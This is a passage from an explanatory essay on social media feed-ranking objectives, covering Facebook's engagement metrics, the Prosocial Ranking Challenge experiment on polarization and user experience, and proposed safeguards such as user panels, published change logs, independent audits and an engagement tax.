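Facebook gave up 50 million hours of use a day in 2017 but wouldn't risk a material loss of MSI in 2020. It seems to have cared most about whichever number it thought the business depended on, and by 2020 it was worried about losing comments and daily users. Even small losses can look expensive. Based on the company's 2020 revenue of $86 billion, the 0.18% drop in visits would cost about $155 million a year if revenue fell in line with visits, while halving the number of angry reactions has no comparable dollar value.

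Stray argues that pursuing a goal other than revenue doesn't necessarily reduce revenue. It would if nothing else changed, but users may return more often to a feed they trust, and suppliers may offer better content. Stray still accepts that social and business goals will sometimes conflict.

### Experiments that measured both

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested the conflict directly, without needing the platforms' cooperation. They recruited 9,386 people in the United States to install a browser extension that could reorder, remove or add posts on Facebook, Reddit and X. A control group of 2,729 saw the ordinary rankings. The rest saw one of five alternative rankings between September 2024 and February 2025, which included the presidential election.

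One method ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion. A second did the same and also ranked posts lower if they contained insults or moral outrage. A third added news from 95 credible and politically varied outlets. A fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value, and a fifth replaced them with posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties. The table gives the average effects of all five methods.

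| Outcome | Change compared with the ordinary ranking |
|---|---|
| Gap between warmth towards one's own party and the other party (100-point scale) | −1.5 points |
| Trust in people generally (100-point scale) | +1.7 points |
| Quality of experiences on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |

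The main index of hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with an altered feed would be less hostile than someone in the control group about 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% if the feed had no effect. The gap in warmth narrowed partly because people felt less warmly towards their own party. The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence.

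An effect this small could be due to chance. The researchers had chosen ten main outcomes in advance, and ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold will produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. Similar results elsewhere make the finding more credible. Stray and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Piccardi and others ranked divisive posts lower on X, which narrowed the gap in warmth by 2.1 points after ten days. In a 2026 study, Gauthier and others switched X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds and found no change in hostility, so the effect probably depends on which alternative feed is used.

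The extension worked only on desktop computers, although people mostly use social media on their phones. It also couldn't change what creators posted. The effect might therefore be larger if a platform adopted one of these methods for everyone, but creators might learn to imitate compassion and curiosity without becoming less divisive.

Adding news reduced hostility the most, by 0.044 standard deviations, but it also worsened people's experience the most, by 0.068. Raising constructive posts while lowering toxic ones reduced hostility by 0.042 without a significant loss in experience. The study was too small to establish which method was better. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that experience may have worsened because the methods had too little testing with users, or because news about the other side is depressing.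 A calmer feed needn't be less pleasant, though. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* describes another experimental algorithm, which gave extreme users less prominence and increased enjoyment.

The increase in time spent on X suggests that a platform's existing ranking doesn't always maximize engagement, as the survey-based systems at Kuaishou and Facebook also showed. But more time doesn't necessarily mean more revenue, and time spent on Facebook and Reddit fell. Researchers and expert judges chose the goals and methods in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, and nobody asked a panel of users whether a little less hostility would justify a slightly worse experience.

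### Safeguards and who could enforce them

A platform can track several measures at once, so that a rise in one doesn't hide a fall in another. The five alternative rankings, for example, would have seemed a success if judged only by time spent on X, but a failure if judged only by user experience. A company could refuse to launch any change that lowers a protected measure by more than a set amount, but its managers could waive that rule or, as Facebook did with MSI, protect the wrong number. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri want people outside the companies to help write public guidelines for platform design, including measures of conflict that platforms could be held to.

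Surveying the same panel of users repeatedly can show whether a metric still measures what it used to. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, a report on a 2020 workshop with researchers and platform staff, recommends paying users for frequent answers. Unpaid surveys tire people out, attract some kinds of users more than others, and reveal little about how one person's views change. But panels are hard to maintain. Responses to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's surveys fell from 16,823 in the first to 5,700 in the second and 3,739 in the third. A platform would need to replace people who leave and check whether those who stay are still typical of its users. It would be better for an independent body to run the panel, because the company could stop the surveys if it disliked the answers.

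Stray argues that companies should keep revising their metrics, because creators learn to game them and the world changes. A published change log would help outsiders tell whether a revision fixes the objective or quietly backs away from its original aim. It would list each important change with its date, reason and test results. X's code releases show that this kind of disclosure is useful, because they let people see how far the weight of a reply had fallen.

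The main objection to publishing weights is that it helps people game them. Some weights may need to stay secret for that reason, especially those used to detect fake accounts. But BuzzFeed and the Spanish parties worked out what Facebook rewarded by watching their own results, years before anyone leaked the points. Secrecy was less of an obstacle to professionals exploiting the change than to ordinary users and researchers trying to understand it.

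Outside auditors can check whether a log is accurate and complete and whether a platform follows its stated objective, but they can't verify that the objective is a good one. The browser extension is a partial model for such audits, since it recorded 196 million items from people's feeds without relying on the platforms' own reports. It couldn't record feeds on phones, internal launch decisions or the tests that companies ran and abandoned, so auditors would need legal access to those. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, and the European Commission can fine them for breaking the law.

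Binding commitments are meant to hold a platform to a better objective when that objective turns out to be expensive. A platform could promise that if the panel's rating of the feed falls by a set amount for three months in a row, it will reverse the latest change or let the panel choose among the alternatives. If Facebook had made such a promise in January 2018, that summer's surveys might have triggered it. No platform in these cases had made one, so there is no direct evidence that it would work. A contract with an independent organizer could make the promise enforceable in court, and a regulator could require such a contract.

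Germano and colleagues propose changing the platform's incentive with an "engagement tax" on each like or share. In their model, the tax makes a platform choose a lower η, which reduces misinformation and polarization without anyone deciding which posts are true. A government could collect the tax, perhaps at a higher rate for politics than for entertainment, though different rates would require officials to classify posts by topic. Platforms would also have a reason to reward something untaxed, such as watch time.
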